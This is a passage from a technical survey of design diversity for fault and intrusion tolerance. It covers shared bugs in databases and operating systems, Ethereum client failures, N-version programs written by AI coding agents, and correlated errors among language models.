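Separately written products can differ in their logic as well as their memory layout, so they may avoid some of these shared flaws. But only a few such products exist, while a randomising compiler can produce a new variant for every restart. The two methods protect against different attacks, so a service can benefit from combining them.

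### Lazarus: changing operating systems as vulnerabilities appear

A set of operating systems that looks safe today may not be safe next month, when someone publishes a vulnerability that two of them share. Lazarus, a system from 2019, therefore changes the set while the service is running. Henriques, Bessani and Neves, in *Diverse Intrusion-tolerant Systems*, describe the method:

1. The manager collects reports of vulnerabilities from several sources and continuously calculates the risk of the current set of replicas.
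2. When the risk rises, it replaces a potentially vulnerable replica with one that should make the replicas' failures as independent as possible.
3. It puts the old replica in quarantine and installs the available patches, so that the replica can return later.

The risk of a set of replicas depends on which vulnerabilities its members share, as well as how many each one has. Suppose four operating systems each have five known vulnerabilities, none of them shared. An attacker needs a different exploit for each replica. In another set, each system has only one vulnerability, but two systems have the same one. A single exploit then compromises two replicas, one more than the service can tolerate. A manager that chose the four systems with the fewest vulnerabilities would pick this second set, even though it is more dangerous.

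Henriques and colleagues tested their prototype with a key-value store, a firewall-like service and a blockchain, and report gains in dependability. Their analysis of past vulnerabilities also supports the basic idea, since they found sets of operating systems that had no vulnerabilities in common for a few years at a time.

The method depends on public information, so it cannot respond to a vulnerability that only the attacker knows. A replacement replica also has to fetch the service's data before it is useful, which could take hours for a large database, while an attacker can start using a published vulnerability at once. Whoever takes over the manager can replace every replica, so the manager needs at least as much protection as Platania and colleagues gave their scheduler.

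### Recovery and diversity since 2025

Fixed schedules restart many healthy replicas and may leave a compromised one running until its turn. TOLERANCE, a newer system described in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), instead uses feedback from the running system to decide when to recover a replica. It also adjusts the number of replicas.

*Recovery Control in Replicated Systems through Autonomous Multiagent Rollout* (Hammar and Li, 2026) extends this kind of decision to replicas whose failures depend on each other. A controller at each replica receives security alerts but cannot determine with certainty whether the replica is faulty. It simulates the likely results of restarting the replica now and of waiting, and weighs the penalty for an unnecessary restart against the penalty for leaving a fault in place. A further penalty applies if more than f replicas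 are faulty or restarting, so the controllers must also avoid restarting too many at once. In experiments with up to 70 replicas, the method incurred lower penalties than the recovery policies in current use.

In this model, a healthy replica's chance of failing rises with the number of faulty replicas linked to it, for example because they run the same operating system. If the basic chance is 1% per time step and two linked replicas are already faulty, it becomes 3%. The model describes cascading failures better than failures with a common cause, because it gives the controllers time to respond to the first failure before others follow. An attacker with one exploit for a shared operating system may strike all the linked replicas at once. A careful intruder may also cause no alerts, but a fixed schedule would still be useful because it does not depend on detection.

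Other recent work tries to reduce the cost of diversity in the protocol itself. *Hard Shell, Reliable Core* (Lawniczak and Distler, 2025) divides a replication protocol into small programs that each perform one step, such as receiving requests from clients. The designer decides which steps an attacker is most likely to reach, and only those steps need different implementations, for example in different programming languages. This lowered the cost by more than 70% compared with earlier systems that also protect only some parts against Byzantine faults.

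The saving is safe only if the designer has correctly judged which steps an attacker can reach. The remaining steps run on separate machines, and the protocol assumes that these can crash but never misbehave in other ways. If an attacker reaches them, the different implementations at the edge of the system no longer help. *PatchyBFT* instead covers the whole protocol and tries to reduce the work needed for each implementation by having language models rewrite its functions.

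## Vulnerabilities shared by different products

BASE and Lazarus both depend on existing products having different faults. Products from competing companies can still share faults if their developers copy code, use the same library or misread the same standard. Researchers have tested for this overlap by checking whether known faults in one product also occur in others.

### Bugs in database servers

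Gashi, Popov and Strigini (2007) studied four database servers in *Fault Tolerance via Diversity for Off-The-Shelf Products*: Interbase, PostgreSQL, Oracle and Microsoft SQL Server. They collected 181 bug reports, which came with scripts to reproduce the failures. They translated the scripts into the other products' dialects of SQL, the standard database language, and ran them on each product that had the necessary features.

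Twelve bugs made two products fail, and none made three fail. Comparing the two products' results would have caught eight of the twelve, because the results differed, or a product crashed or reported an error. The other four made both products give the same wrong result without warning.

| Pair | Bugs that made at least one fail | Bugs that made both fail | Bugs that comparison would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
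| Interbase, PostgreSQL | 49 | 1 | 1 |
| Interbase, Oracle | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Interbase, SQL Server | 43 | 3 | 2 |
| PostgreSQL, Oracle | 33 | 1 | 0 |
| PostgreSQL, SQL Server | 48 | 7 | 1 |
| Oracle, SQL Server | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Twelve of the 181 bugs made two products fail, but that proportion slightly overstates how diverse the products were. Seventy of the bugs could not have affected a second product because they involved features that only one had. Of the 111 that could run on at least two products, about one in nine made two fail.

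Comparing results is especially useful for databases because many of their failures are silent. Depending on the product, between 44% and 66% of the bugs that caused a failure produced a wrong result or another fault without an error message. Ordinary database replication is designed for servers that crash or report an error when they fail, so it would not detect these failures.

In a second study, Gashi and colleagues tested 92 newer bug reports for PostgreSQL and Firebird. Five bugs made two products fail, and again none made three fail. Comparing the products' outputs would have revealed the failures from all five bugs, except on a few inputs for one of them.

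One of the five shows how two products can share a fault without any sign of shared code. Suppose a table has rows numbered 0, 1 and 2, a rule forbids duplicate numbers, and a command adds two to every number. The final numbers, 2, 3 and 4, obey the rule. PostgreSQL and Firebird checked the rule after changing each row, found two rows numbered 2, and rejected the command. In every variation the researchers tried, either both products failed or neither did.

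Firebird shares code with Interbase because it is Interbase's open-source descendant. Of the 84 bugs that made at least one of these two products fail, 57 made both fail, and in 33 cases comparing the two products would have missed the failure. A buyer who chose both because they had different names would have gained little protection. Two releases of PostgreSQL shared a smaller proportion of bugs, 35 out of 93. Running an old and a new release side by side can therefore protect against some of the bugs that an upgrade introduces.

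### Security flaws in operating systems

In *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (2011), Garcia, Bessani and colleagues counted the flaws that operating systems share. They used the US National Vulnerability Database, which lists the affected products in each entry. For 11 systems from the BSD, Solaris, Linux and Windows families, they found 2,120 entries from 1994 to September 2010. They discarded those that were disputed or did not explain the flaw, which left 1,887. Their 2013 paper, *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance*, extended the count to the end of 2011, with 2,270 usable entries.

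They considered three kinds of server. The first runs everything that comes with the operating system. The second has no unnecessary applications. The third is like the second but sits in a locked room with remote logins disabled, so only flaws exploitable over the network matter. The table gives the number of flaws that some of the pairs in the later study share.

| Pair | All flaws | Without applications | Without applications, network only |
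|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000, Windows 2003 | 265 | 120 | 85 |
| Debian, Red Hat | 66 | 28 | 13 |
| OpenBSD, FreeBSD | 57 | 49 | 33 |
| Solaris, Red Hat | 17 | 10 | 6 |
| Solaris, Debian | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| OpenBSD, Windows 2003 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| NetBSD, Ubuntu | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the 2011 study, excluding flaws in applications and flaws that need local access reduced the number of shared flaws by 56% on average. More than half of the 55 pairs then shared at most one flaw.

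This makes a service safer but does not necessarily make the systems more diverse, because it also removes flaws that they do not share. In the later data, OpenBSD's total falls from 153 flaws to 62, while the proportion it shares with FreeBSD rises from 37% to 53%. The proportion of Debian's flaws that Red Hat shares rises from 31% to 46%.

Past flaws were a useful guide to future ones. Using data on flaws up to 2005, Garcia and colleagues chose the four operating systems with the least in common: Windows 2003, Solaris, Debian and OpenBSD. From 2006 to 2010, only one network flaw affected more than one of them, and it affected two. Four copies of Debian, which had the fewest flaws up to 2005, would have had nine network flaws over the same period, each affecting all four replicas. The mixed group is much better, but a service with four replicas tolerates only one faulty replica, so even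 a flaw shared by two could defeat it.

Operating systems from different families sometimes share code. A flaw in the remote-login program telnet let attackers run commands on OpenBSD, NetBSD, FreeBSD and Solaris. Garcia and colleagues found that several of the most widely shared flaws were in the software for TCP/IP, the basic internet protocols, and note that operating systems often reuse this code. The TCP/IP flaws let attackers disrupt a system but not read or change its data.

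### What a list of flaws can hide

Gashi and colleagues could run each script and observe the result. Garcia and colleagues had to rely on the vulnerability database's lists of affected products, because the database contains no working attacks. Whoever reported a flaw may have tested every product on the list or merely suspected that some were affected.

Lists of affected systems are not always reliable. In 2011, Garcia and colleagues reported that one flaw in TCP affected nine systems, but in 2013 they reported that it affected six. Red Hat was not among the six, although it had acknowledged that the flaw affected some of its releases.

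One entry may also cover flaws in separately written programs. A 2008 entry describes a flaw in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, that affected both Linux and Windows. In 2011, Garcia and colleagues explained the flaw by the similar way in which different systems implement the protocol. This fits better than their 2013 explanation, a bug in the widely used DNS server BIND, because Windows has its own DNS server. The cause matters to a designer because replacing BIND on some replicas would remove a bug in BIND but might not remove a weakness that comes from the protocol. An attacker may also need a different exploit for each product listed in the same entry.

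Reports are also a biased sample. Security researchers give more attention to popular products, and when they discover a new type of flaw, they look for more of the same type. Two obscure systems may have few known flaws in common because few people have looked. Database users are more likely to report a crash than a subtly wrong result. Gashi and colleagues thought that this would make diversity look less useful than it is, since comparison is most needed to catch subtle failures.

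Combining all releases of a product probably overstates how many flaws two installations share. Debian and Red Hat shared 11 network flaws in the 2011 study. But when Garcia and colleagues compared three releases of each, seven of the nine pairs shared none, and the other two shared one each.

Even perfect lists of bugs would not give the probability of a joint failure, because one bug may affect thousands of users every day while another may never affect anyone. Neither group could obtain the failure or attack counts needed to tell such bugs apart.

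### Ethereum's one-third and two-thirds thresholds

Ethereum, a public blockchain, uses different implementations on a large scale. Participants called validators deposit its currency, ether (ETH), as a stake and vote on new blocks of transactions. Each validator relies on two programs, an execution client that processes transactions and a consensus client that handles the votes. Separate teams write several clients of each kind from common specifications, in languages such as Go, Rust and Java.

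Blocks become final when validators with at least two thirds of the stake vote for them. This rule applies the one-third limit of Byzantine protocols to stake instead of replicas. The effect of a faulty client therefore depends on how much stake relies on it.

| Share of stake using the client | If the client stops | If the client accepts an invalid block |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one third | The others can still finalise blocks | The others can finalise the correct chain |
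| Between one third and two thirds | No new blocks become final | The chain splits, and at first neither side can finalise |
| More than two thirds | No new blocks become final | The invalid chain can become final |

The last case is hard to undo. Validators who have finalised an invalid chain cannot simply vote for the correct one, because Ethereum takes stake away from validators who cast contradictory votes.

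A client with less than two thirds of the stake can also finalise an invalid chain if nobody fixes the fault in time. When finality stops for long enough, validators who are not voting on a chain gradually lose their stake on that chain. If 60% of the stake is on the invalid chain, that share reaches two thirds once the missing 40% has shrunk to 30% of the original total. The correct chain takes longer to reach two thirds because its missing 60% must shrink to 20%.

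### When one client fails

On 21 January 2024, a bug stopped the execution client Nethermind from processing blocks. According to Blockworks' *Coinbase confronts client diversity risk following Nethermind bug*, the bug affected 8% of validators, and the developers fixed it within four hours. The same article put the share of Geth, the most popular execution client, at 84%, so a similar bug in Geth would have stopped finality.

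Validators also have a financial reason to avoid the most popular client. FXStreet (2024) quoted an estimate that a validator could lose 90% of its stake in about 40 days if a majority client failed, compared with 0.4% if a minority client did. Nethermind's share rose from about 8% to 14% two days after its bug.

In September 2025, some Ethereum nodes (computers connected to the network) running the execution client Reth stalled. Reth's *Incident Summary* explains that the client had stored incorrect data, which later made it calculate the wrong fingerprint for the blockchain's state. Only a small share of Reth nodes stalled, according to The Block's *Bug in Paradigm’s Reth client briefly disrupts multiple Ethereum nodes* (2025).

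Reth's code also runs inside other products. BuilderNet (2025), a service that assembles blocks for validators, used a copy of Reth that lacked an update required by that December's change to Ethereum's rules. For about 55 minutes it produced mostly invalid blocks, and only three reached the chain. Counting how many nodes run each client would not reveal this kind of dependency.

The consensus client Prysm had a larger failure on 4 December 2025, a day after the Fusaka upgrade. *Mainnet postmortems*, by Prysm's developer Offchain Labs, reports that Prysm received votes from nodes that were probably out of date. To check these votes, Prysm rebuilt old states of the chain, sometimes attempting the same work hundreds of times at once, until nearly all Prysm nodes ran out of resources. Participation in voting fell to 75%, and 248 of 1,344 blocks were missing. The fault had been on test networks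 for a month without being triggered.

Ethereum kept finalising blocks because Prysm had less than a third of the stake. *Post Fusaka issues summary* puts the drop in votes at about 20 percentage points, roughly Prysm's share of nodes. However, Offchain Labs reported that the incident might have left another client, Lighthouse, with more than 56% of the network, which would make Ethereum more dependent on it.

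### When several clients fail together

Prysm had failed in a similar way in May 2023, and Teku, a consensus client from another company, failed with it. Both used up their resources rebuilding old states to check late votes. Participation fell as low as 30.7%, and on the second day of trouble Ethereum went nine epochs, nearly an hour, without finality. Offchain Labs noted that Prysm had only 33% of the network, so Prysm alone could not have caused the drop.

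Lighthouse kept working because it discarded the late votes. Prysm's developers had designed their client to keep them so that it could choose the right chain if the network split. They acknowledged that Lighthouse's method was better in this incident, but thought it would have caused trouble in a real split. Forced diversity aims for this kind of difference between designs.

Three execution clients failed together on 24 February 2025, when developers tested an upgrade called Pectra on Holesky, one of Ethereum's test networks. Seri-Levi's *The Pectra Holesky Incident* explains that Geth, Nethermind and Besu accepted the same invalid block. Erigon and Reth rejected it. The three clients that failed had the wrong address for the contract that receives validators' deposits. This address differs between Ethereum networks. According to EtherWorld's *Aftermath of Holesky Testnet Incident*, some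 clients had an address of all zeros and others had the main network's address, but both errors caused the same failure.

More than two thirds of the validators voted for the invalid block. Using a different consensus client did not protect them. ChainSafe's *Lodestar Holesky Rescue Retrospective* explains that the team behind the consensus client Lodestar ran all its Holesky validators with Geth, so they followed the invalid chain too.

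The execution teams corrected the address quickly, but the invalid chain already had the most votes, so Lighthouse nodes struggled to find the correct chain. Without finality, they could not delete old data, so their disk use grew from about 20 gigabytes to more than a terabyte. Many also ran out of memory. Four days after the upgrade, EthStaker was still asking operators to bring their validators back online (*Holesky invalid block*, 2025).

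During that week, a bug report showed that Nethermind and Geth could return different results for a cryptographic check. The check multiplies the results for several pairs of points and tests whether the product is 1. According to a note in the specification, if any input was a special point called infinity, the "pairing result will be 1". *BLS12-381 Pairing Consensus Issue* (2025) explains that this could mean ignoring the pair containing infinity and checking the rest, or accepting the whole input immediately. The specification's author meant the first, but Nethermind did the second. Its developers shipped a fix 70 minutes after the teams confirmed the problem, before the change reached the main network.

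On another test network, Sepolia, a fault in the network's own deposit contract prevented many execution clients from adding transactions to blocks on 5 March 2025. The clients were separate programs, but they all had to process the same contract. Beiko (2025), in *Sepolia Pectra Incident Update*, wrote that the problem came from Sepolia's configuration and could not occur on the main network. Validators restored normal service after about six and a half hours.

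Most bugs still affect only one client. *Fusaka (EIP-7607) Retrospective* lists bugs found in 11 clients around the December 2025 upgrade, and most are different. But Teku and Besu, both written in Java, each had an error that typically occurs when a program changes a collection of data while reading through it. Geth and Erigon both needed corrections to their code for raising numbers to a power.

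### Recent client shares

Ethernodes' *Ethereum Mainnet Statistics*, a live count that carries no date, shows the following shares.

| Execution client | Share of nodes | Consensus client | Share of nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geth | 37% | Lighthouse | 55% |
| Nethermind | 27% | Prysm | 21% |
| Reth | 16% | Teku | 9% |
| Besu | 12% | Nimbus | 7% |
| Erigon | 5% | Lodestar | 4% |

Another 1% of execution nodes appear under the name "go-ethereum", which is Geth's full name. Geth and Lighthouse each have a share above one third, so if stake is distributed the same way, a bug that stopped either would stop finality. The guide *Client diversity*, on Ethereum's official website, recommends keeping every consensus client below 33%.

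But these figures are counts of nodes, and one node may serve many validators while another serves none. An undated chart in the same guide shows Nethermind at 38%, which would put it above one third as well.

Some operators now run several clients themselves. RockLogic, a company quoted in LambdaClass' *Six months of ethrex in production*, uses five execution clients and six consensus clients. Operators can also use software that casts a vote only when enough of their clients agree. Setting the number that must agree is again a choice between voting and comparing. On Holesky, three of the five main execution clients accepted the invalid block, so an operator who ran all five and required three to agree would have voted for it. Requiring four would have prevented that vote, but it would also have prevented a vote for the correct block.

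## Program versions written by AI

For decades, N-version programming was too expensive for most projects because each extra version needed another team. Large language models have removed much of that cost. A coding agent, which is a language model with tools for writing, running and correcting code, can turn a specification into a program with little human help. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) describes how one researcher prompted two such agents to build 34 chess engines in 17 programming languages.

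*Galápagos* (Ron, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to automate N-version programming, used the model GPT-4o to rewrite 30 short functions from cryptography and multimedia libraries. Of the 600 rewrites, 170 passed both testing and a proof tool's check that they were equivalent to the original. The system runs several rewrites together and stops if their results differ. Equivalent rewrites repeat any mistake in the original, so they protect only against faults in the compiler, which may mistranslate one rewrite but not another.

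*Jas* (Hickey, 2026) describes five versions of a drawing program for different platforms, which Hickey and an AI assistant built from a specification in an estimated 120 to 160 hours of evening work. The versions were for comparison during testing, not for voting. In two of them, a user who dragged a green's saturation down to zero and back up got red, because the specification did not require the program to remember the hue. Hickey found that most such gaps in the specification appeared as soon as there was a second version to compare with the first. Testing by hand became the largest remaining task, and it grows with every version.

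Hickey acknowledged that versions written by AI are less independent than those written by human teams, because the models learned from overlapping data. Thomas (2026) raised the same concern in *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, and compared the models to Knight and Leveson's students, who had been taught similarly.

### The 1986 problem again

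Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave coding agents the missile-launch specification that Knight and Leveson had given their students. They used five agent tools (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) with a total of 23 models, and asked each model for three programs, one each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of these 69 attempts, 12 produced no usable program, five produced a program that crashed at once, and four produced one that gave a wrong output in the 200 acceptance tests. The researchers ran the other 48 programs on the same million random inputs and counted failures as Knight and Leveson had.

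Twenty-seven programs never failed, and the worst failed on 10,469 inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

| Programs | Number | Coincident failures expected | Coincident failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 18 | 24 | 419 |
| Rust | 17 | 4.9 | 419 |
| Pascal | 13 | 2.7 | 419 |
| All | 48 | 115 | 429 |

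Overall, coincident failures were 3.7 times as common as expected, compared with ten times in 1986. The worst program lowers this ratio because it fails so often that many coincident failures would be expected by chance. Without that program, about 31 coincident failures would be expected but all 429 would still occur, so the lower ratio does not mean that the agents came closer to independence.

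The count also leaves out how many programs fail at once. In the 1986 experiment, no input caused more than eight of the 27 programs to fail. Ron and colleagues' figures imply that 18 of their 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, and that another two both failed on ten other inputs.

Neither the language nor the tool made much difference to this group. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65% of pairs from the same tool failed on identical inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different tools and 55% of pairs in different languages. Shape of Code's *A model of fault experiences for a single functionality program* (2026) reran two programs with equal failure counts on five other sets of a million inputs. Their counts then differed by at most two, so the underlying mistakes were slightly different, but the difference would have little effect on voting.

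The main shared fault was a mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions test whether three of the radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A correct program finds the smallest circle that encloses the points. The faulty programs calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points and is much larger than necessary when the triangle is flat. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 5 and the circumcircle has a radius of 13. A program with this fault would wrongly report that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 6.

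Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but that seems wrong for the circumcircle, since whether three points fit inside a circle has only one answer. The specification was ambiguous about how to measure an angle. Some programs written with Gemini 3.1 Pro failed because two methods that are equivalent in exact arithmetic gave different results when the supplied function compared the numbers to limited precision. The students' cosine fault arose in much the same way.

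### What voting gained

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took each group's majority output. Single programs failed on an average of 387 inputs per million and groups on an average of 131, so voting prevented about two thirds of the failures. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

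Most of that improvement comes from outvoting one bad program. The 48 programs failed 18,597 times in all, and the worst one accounted for 56% of those failures. Without it, an average program fails on 173 inputs and an average group fails on about 123, so voting prevents only 29% of the failures.

Voting did little about the shared fault. Of the 17,296 groups, 11,844 never failed. The other 5,452 failed an average of 416 times each, close to the full 419. Of these, 5,406 contain two or three of the 18 programs that share the fault, and so have the fault themselves. The other 46 contain both of the programs that share the ten other failures.

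If the programs had failed independently, an average group would have failed on about 0.3 inputs in a million. Larger groups would not have come much closer to that rate, because 37.5% of the programs are wrong on the 419 inputs. That is below the one-half at which adding versions starts to do harm, but not far enough below for voting to work well. In a random group of three programs, a majority has the shared fault 31% of the time, and in a group of five the figure would still be 27%.

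Voting among the students' programs in 1986 prevented 95% of failures. The agents' programs gained less from voting because their failures came mostly from one mistake that many of them shared. A program picked at random from the 48 had a 56% chance of having no observed failures, and a voting group of three picked at random had a 68% chance.

All these rates depend on the inputs. Ron and colleagues scattered the radar points evenly over a square. When Shape of Code's *Impact of input distribution on faults experienced* (2026) moved the points closer together, three of the programs failed up to 3.9 times as often.

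### How much of the possible gain voting achieves

Judging how often models share mistakes requires more than a single specification with one tempting mistake in it. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 programming-contest problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Twelve models attempted each problem five times in each of five languages with each of three types of prompt, producing about 200,000 programs. The researchers discarded the 41% that did not pass three basic tests.

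They then measured what they call redundancy effectiveness. They count a program as correct on a problem if it passes every test, and a voted group as correct if a majority of its programs passes each test. Reliability is the share of cases that are correct. Redundancy effectiveness compares the gain from voting with the gain that independent failures would have allowed:

(reliability of the voted group − average reliability of its members) / (reliability if failures were independent − average reliability of its members).

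A value of 1 means that voting gained everything independence would have allowed, 0 means that it gained nothing, and a negative value means that it did harm. On average, one program had a reliability of 0.88 and a group of five had 0.91. The effectiveness of 0.44 implies that independent failures would have raised reliability to roughly 0.95. (The 0.88 is hard to reconcile with another of their figures, since only 68% of the programs that survived the filter passed all their tests. Redundancy effectiveness depends less on this starting level than reliability does.)

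| Programs in the group | Effectiveness, three versions | Effectiveness, five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same type of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different types of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Using different models helped most. The prompts made little difference, even though one type asked for an unconventional or creative solution. The choice of models mattered more than simply using two. Groups that combined GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 0.59 with three versions and 0.69 with five, while one pair of weak models did worse with voting than without it.

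No combination of models was more reliable than the best single model. The most reliable groups, drawn from GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, scored 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone scored 0.98. Nogueira and colleagues therefore advise developers to test the strongest model by itself before paying for several. Their twelve models did not include the largest and most capable ones available.

To measure overlap, they counted the tests that both programs in a pair failed and scored each pair by how many standard deviations this count was above the number expected by chance. The average score was 2.0 on ordinary tests and 3.4 on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. Part of the increase arises because each problem had more edge cases than ordinary tests, which raises the maximum score. Two programs that fail exactly the same tests out of T score √(T − 1), which is 3 for the ten ordinary tests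 and about 4.4 for the twenty or so edge cases. As a share of these maximums, the overlap rises from about 68% to 77%, so failures do coincide more on edge cases, but the increase is smaller than in the raw scores.

The researchers also read about 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, about how values on a grid connect, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most of them had the same underlying flaw: they used totals such as the grid's size and ignored how the values were arranged. Their differing test results make such programs look diverse, and voting may even help, but a new input could make them all fail. On another problem, 254 programs ran out of time because they repeated a step many times instead of calculating the result directly. Four models wrote 209 of these programs, and the strongest models wrote none.

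The estimate of how well independent versions would have done assumes that all tests within a category are equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee had shown that any group of programmers would fall short of such a standard. Nogueira and colleagues did not run comparable programs written by people, so an effectiveness of 0.44 could be better or worse than human teams would achieve.

### Pairing human programs with AI programs

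In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) compared programs written by people with programs written by language models. They took three problems from the contest website that van der Meulen had studied, where people had submitted thousands of programs before language models could write code. They then had 14 models write programs for the same problems in C, C++, Java and Pascal.

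Almeida and colleagues studied one-out-of-two pairs, which fail only when both programs fail on the same input. The gain is the average failure rate of one program divided by the average failure rate of a pair. If failures are independent and each program fails with probability p, the gain is 1/p, which is the independence line. To compare groups of programs at equal reliability, the researchers removed the worst programs step by step until the average failure rates matched.

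| Problem | Failure rate of one program | Gain, two human programs | Gain, two AI programs | Gain, one of each | Independence line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1 | 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Factovisors | 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

On both problems, a human program and an AI program made a better pair than two of either kind. The covariance formula for two development processes predicts this if programs written by people and by models tend to fail on different inputs. But on Factovisors, which asks whether one number divides the factorial of another, the gain was less than half a percent of what independent failures would give.

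In the 3n+1 problem, a program receives two numbers and has to search the range between them. On 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, about 43% of the human programs failed, compared with only 2.5% of those by commercial models. The tests combine every first number from 1 to 100 with every second number from 1 to 50, and the larger number comes first in exactly 3,725 of these combinations. Many people had presumably assumed that the smaller number would come first. Programs by the models that Almeida and colleagues ran on their own machines also did poorly on the same tests, so a recommendation to pair a person with an AI should specify the kind of model.

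For some selections of 3n+1 programs, the human-AI pairs had larger reliability gains than independent failures would give. This requires negative covariance, which Littlewood and Miller had shown to be possible. The largest gain was 2.9 million, at a failure rate where independence would give 100,000. Almeida and colleagues call this figure deceptive and attribute the pair's reliability almost entirely to the human program.

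Extreme gains are fragile for a more general reason. Suppose a pool contains 1,205 perfect programs and one that fails on a share q of the tests:

1. A program drawn at random fails with probability q/1,206.
2. Two draws both fail only if both pick the faulty program, which happens with probability q/1,206².
3. The gain is the first figure divided by the second, which is 1,206 whatever q is.

The AI pool for the third problem, Factors and Factorials, contained 1,205 perfect programs, and its gain at a failure rate of about one in 100,000 was 1,206. The human pool contained 2,091 perfect programs and had a gain of 2,093, the gain it would have if two faulty programs remained and failed on different tests. The number of perfect programs in each pool explains the difference better than superior diversity among the human programs, which is how Almeida and colleagues interpret it.

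The gain measured for pairs drawn from two different pools is even more fragile. By that stage, each pool may have only a few faulty programs left. If those in one pool happen to fail none of the same tests as those in the other, the pairs never fail and the gain is infinite. One more faulty program could reduce it to a few thousand. The results above the line therefore show that negative covariance can occur, but they are weak evidence that a developer could produce it on purpose.

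Without this filtering, the gains were far smaller. Pairing an AI program with a human one gave a gain of about 2.3 on 3n+1, 8.2 on Factors and Factorials, and 15.2 on Factovisors. These figures did not change with temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are. Almeida and colleagues take this as a sign that randomness does not change the basic difference between human and AI failures. A simpler explanation is that the gain mostly reflects the human program's own reliability. Where 43% of human programs fail, adding one reduces failures by a factor of 1/0.43, or 2.3.

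The gain for pairs of AI programs rose to 3.5 on 3n+1 and 4.7 on Factovisors at the highest temperature setting. That setting also produced more unusable code, and the number of valid Factovisors programs fell from 3,723 to 1,964.

The study's human programs were all written without AI assistance. This is its main strength, because it allows a clean comparison with AI-written programs, but it also limits the study's use. Programmers now often work with the same models that would write the AI version in a human-AI pair, so their mistakes may differ less from the models' mistakes than they used to.

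### Three verdicts on similar evidence

Ron and colleagues conclude that N-version programming with agents is useful. Nogueira and colleagues find that shared failures severely limit it, while Almeida and colleagues find that models are a cheap source of useful diversity. Much of the disagreement arises because the groups compared different things and used different methods.

Among the missile-launch programs, 56% of single programs and 68% of groups of three never failed. If the programs had failed independently, the failure counts imply that about 89% of groups would have completed the million inputs without a failure. Voting therefore gained 12 of a possible 33 percentage points, an effectiveness of about 0.37 on the measure used by Nogueira and colleagues. This is slightly below the 0.44 they found for different models and considered disappointing. Ron and colleagues judged voting more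 favourably because they compared the voted group with an average program, and the worst program made that average worse. Since 27 of their programs never failed, no group could have beaten the best single program.

Almeida and colleagues report larger gains partly because they set an easier task, in which a pair needs only one correct program and a way to identify it. In the missile-launch data, both programs in an average pair fail on about 57 inputs in a million. That is nearly a sevenfold gain over a single program, compared with a threefold gain for majority voting. They also remove poor programs, which raises the gain further as long as the remaining programs do not share a fault. Removing poor programs would have done little about the circumcircle fault, because the 18 programs that had it included most of the otherwise reliable ones that ever failed.

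Cheap versions may be more useful for finding such a fault than for outvoting it. The circumcircle fault affects about one input in 2,400, so 200 acceptance tests will miss it 92% of the time. If all 48 programs were run on 10,000 random inputs, there would be a 98% chance that 18 of them would disagree with the other 30 on at least one input. The developer could see from the disagreement that something was wrong without already knowing the right answer, and could then correct the fault in every version.

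## Errors shared by different language models

A user who doubts one AI model's answer can ask a model from another company. This helps only if the two models tend to make different mistakes, and several studies since 2025 have measured whether they do. The outputs in Knight and Leveson's experiment were yes or no, but a question put to a language model usually has several possible wrong answers, so two models that both get it wrong may give the same answer or different ones.

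### Four measures

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement when both are wrong | Of the questions two models both get wrong, the share on which they give the same answer | How often they fail together in the first place |
| Error correlation | Whether two models' errors tend to fall on the same questions | Whether the wrong answers match, and how larger groups fail |
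| All-fail rate | The share of questions that every model gets wrong | Errors that most models share but at least one avoids, which can still win a vote |
| Joint acceptance of a false claim | The share of false claims that both models call true | True claims that both models reject |

Error correlation and the rate of agreement when both models are wrong can rank pairs of models in opposite orders. Suppose four models each get 100 out of 1,000 four-option questions wrong. The first two are both wrong on 10 questions, as independence predicts, and give the same wrong answer every time. The other two are both wrong on 90 questions and give the same wrong answer on 30. The first pair has 100% agreement when both are wrong and an error correlation of 0, while the second has 33% agreement and a correlation of 0.89. Someone who trusts an answer whenever two models agree would accept 10 wrong answers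 from the first pair and 30 from the second, so the correlation better indicates the risk in this case.

### Agreement on wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of more than 350 models, mostly from two leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On Stanford University's Helm leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two of these models were both wrong, they chose the same option 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% at random.

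Accurate models gave the same answer more often than weak ones when both models in a pair were wrong. The regression that Kim and colleagues fitted to the Helm data predicts that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, will agree on about 74% of their joint errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related, but agreement this close suggests that buying from two companies may not guarantee two different models.

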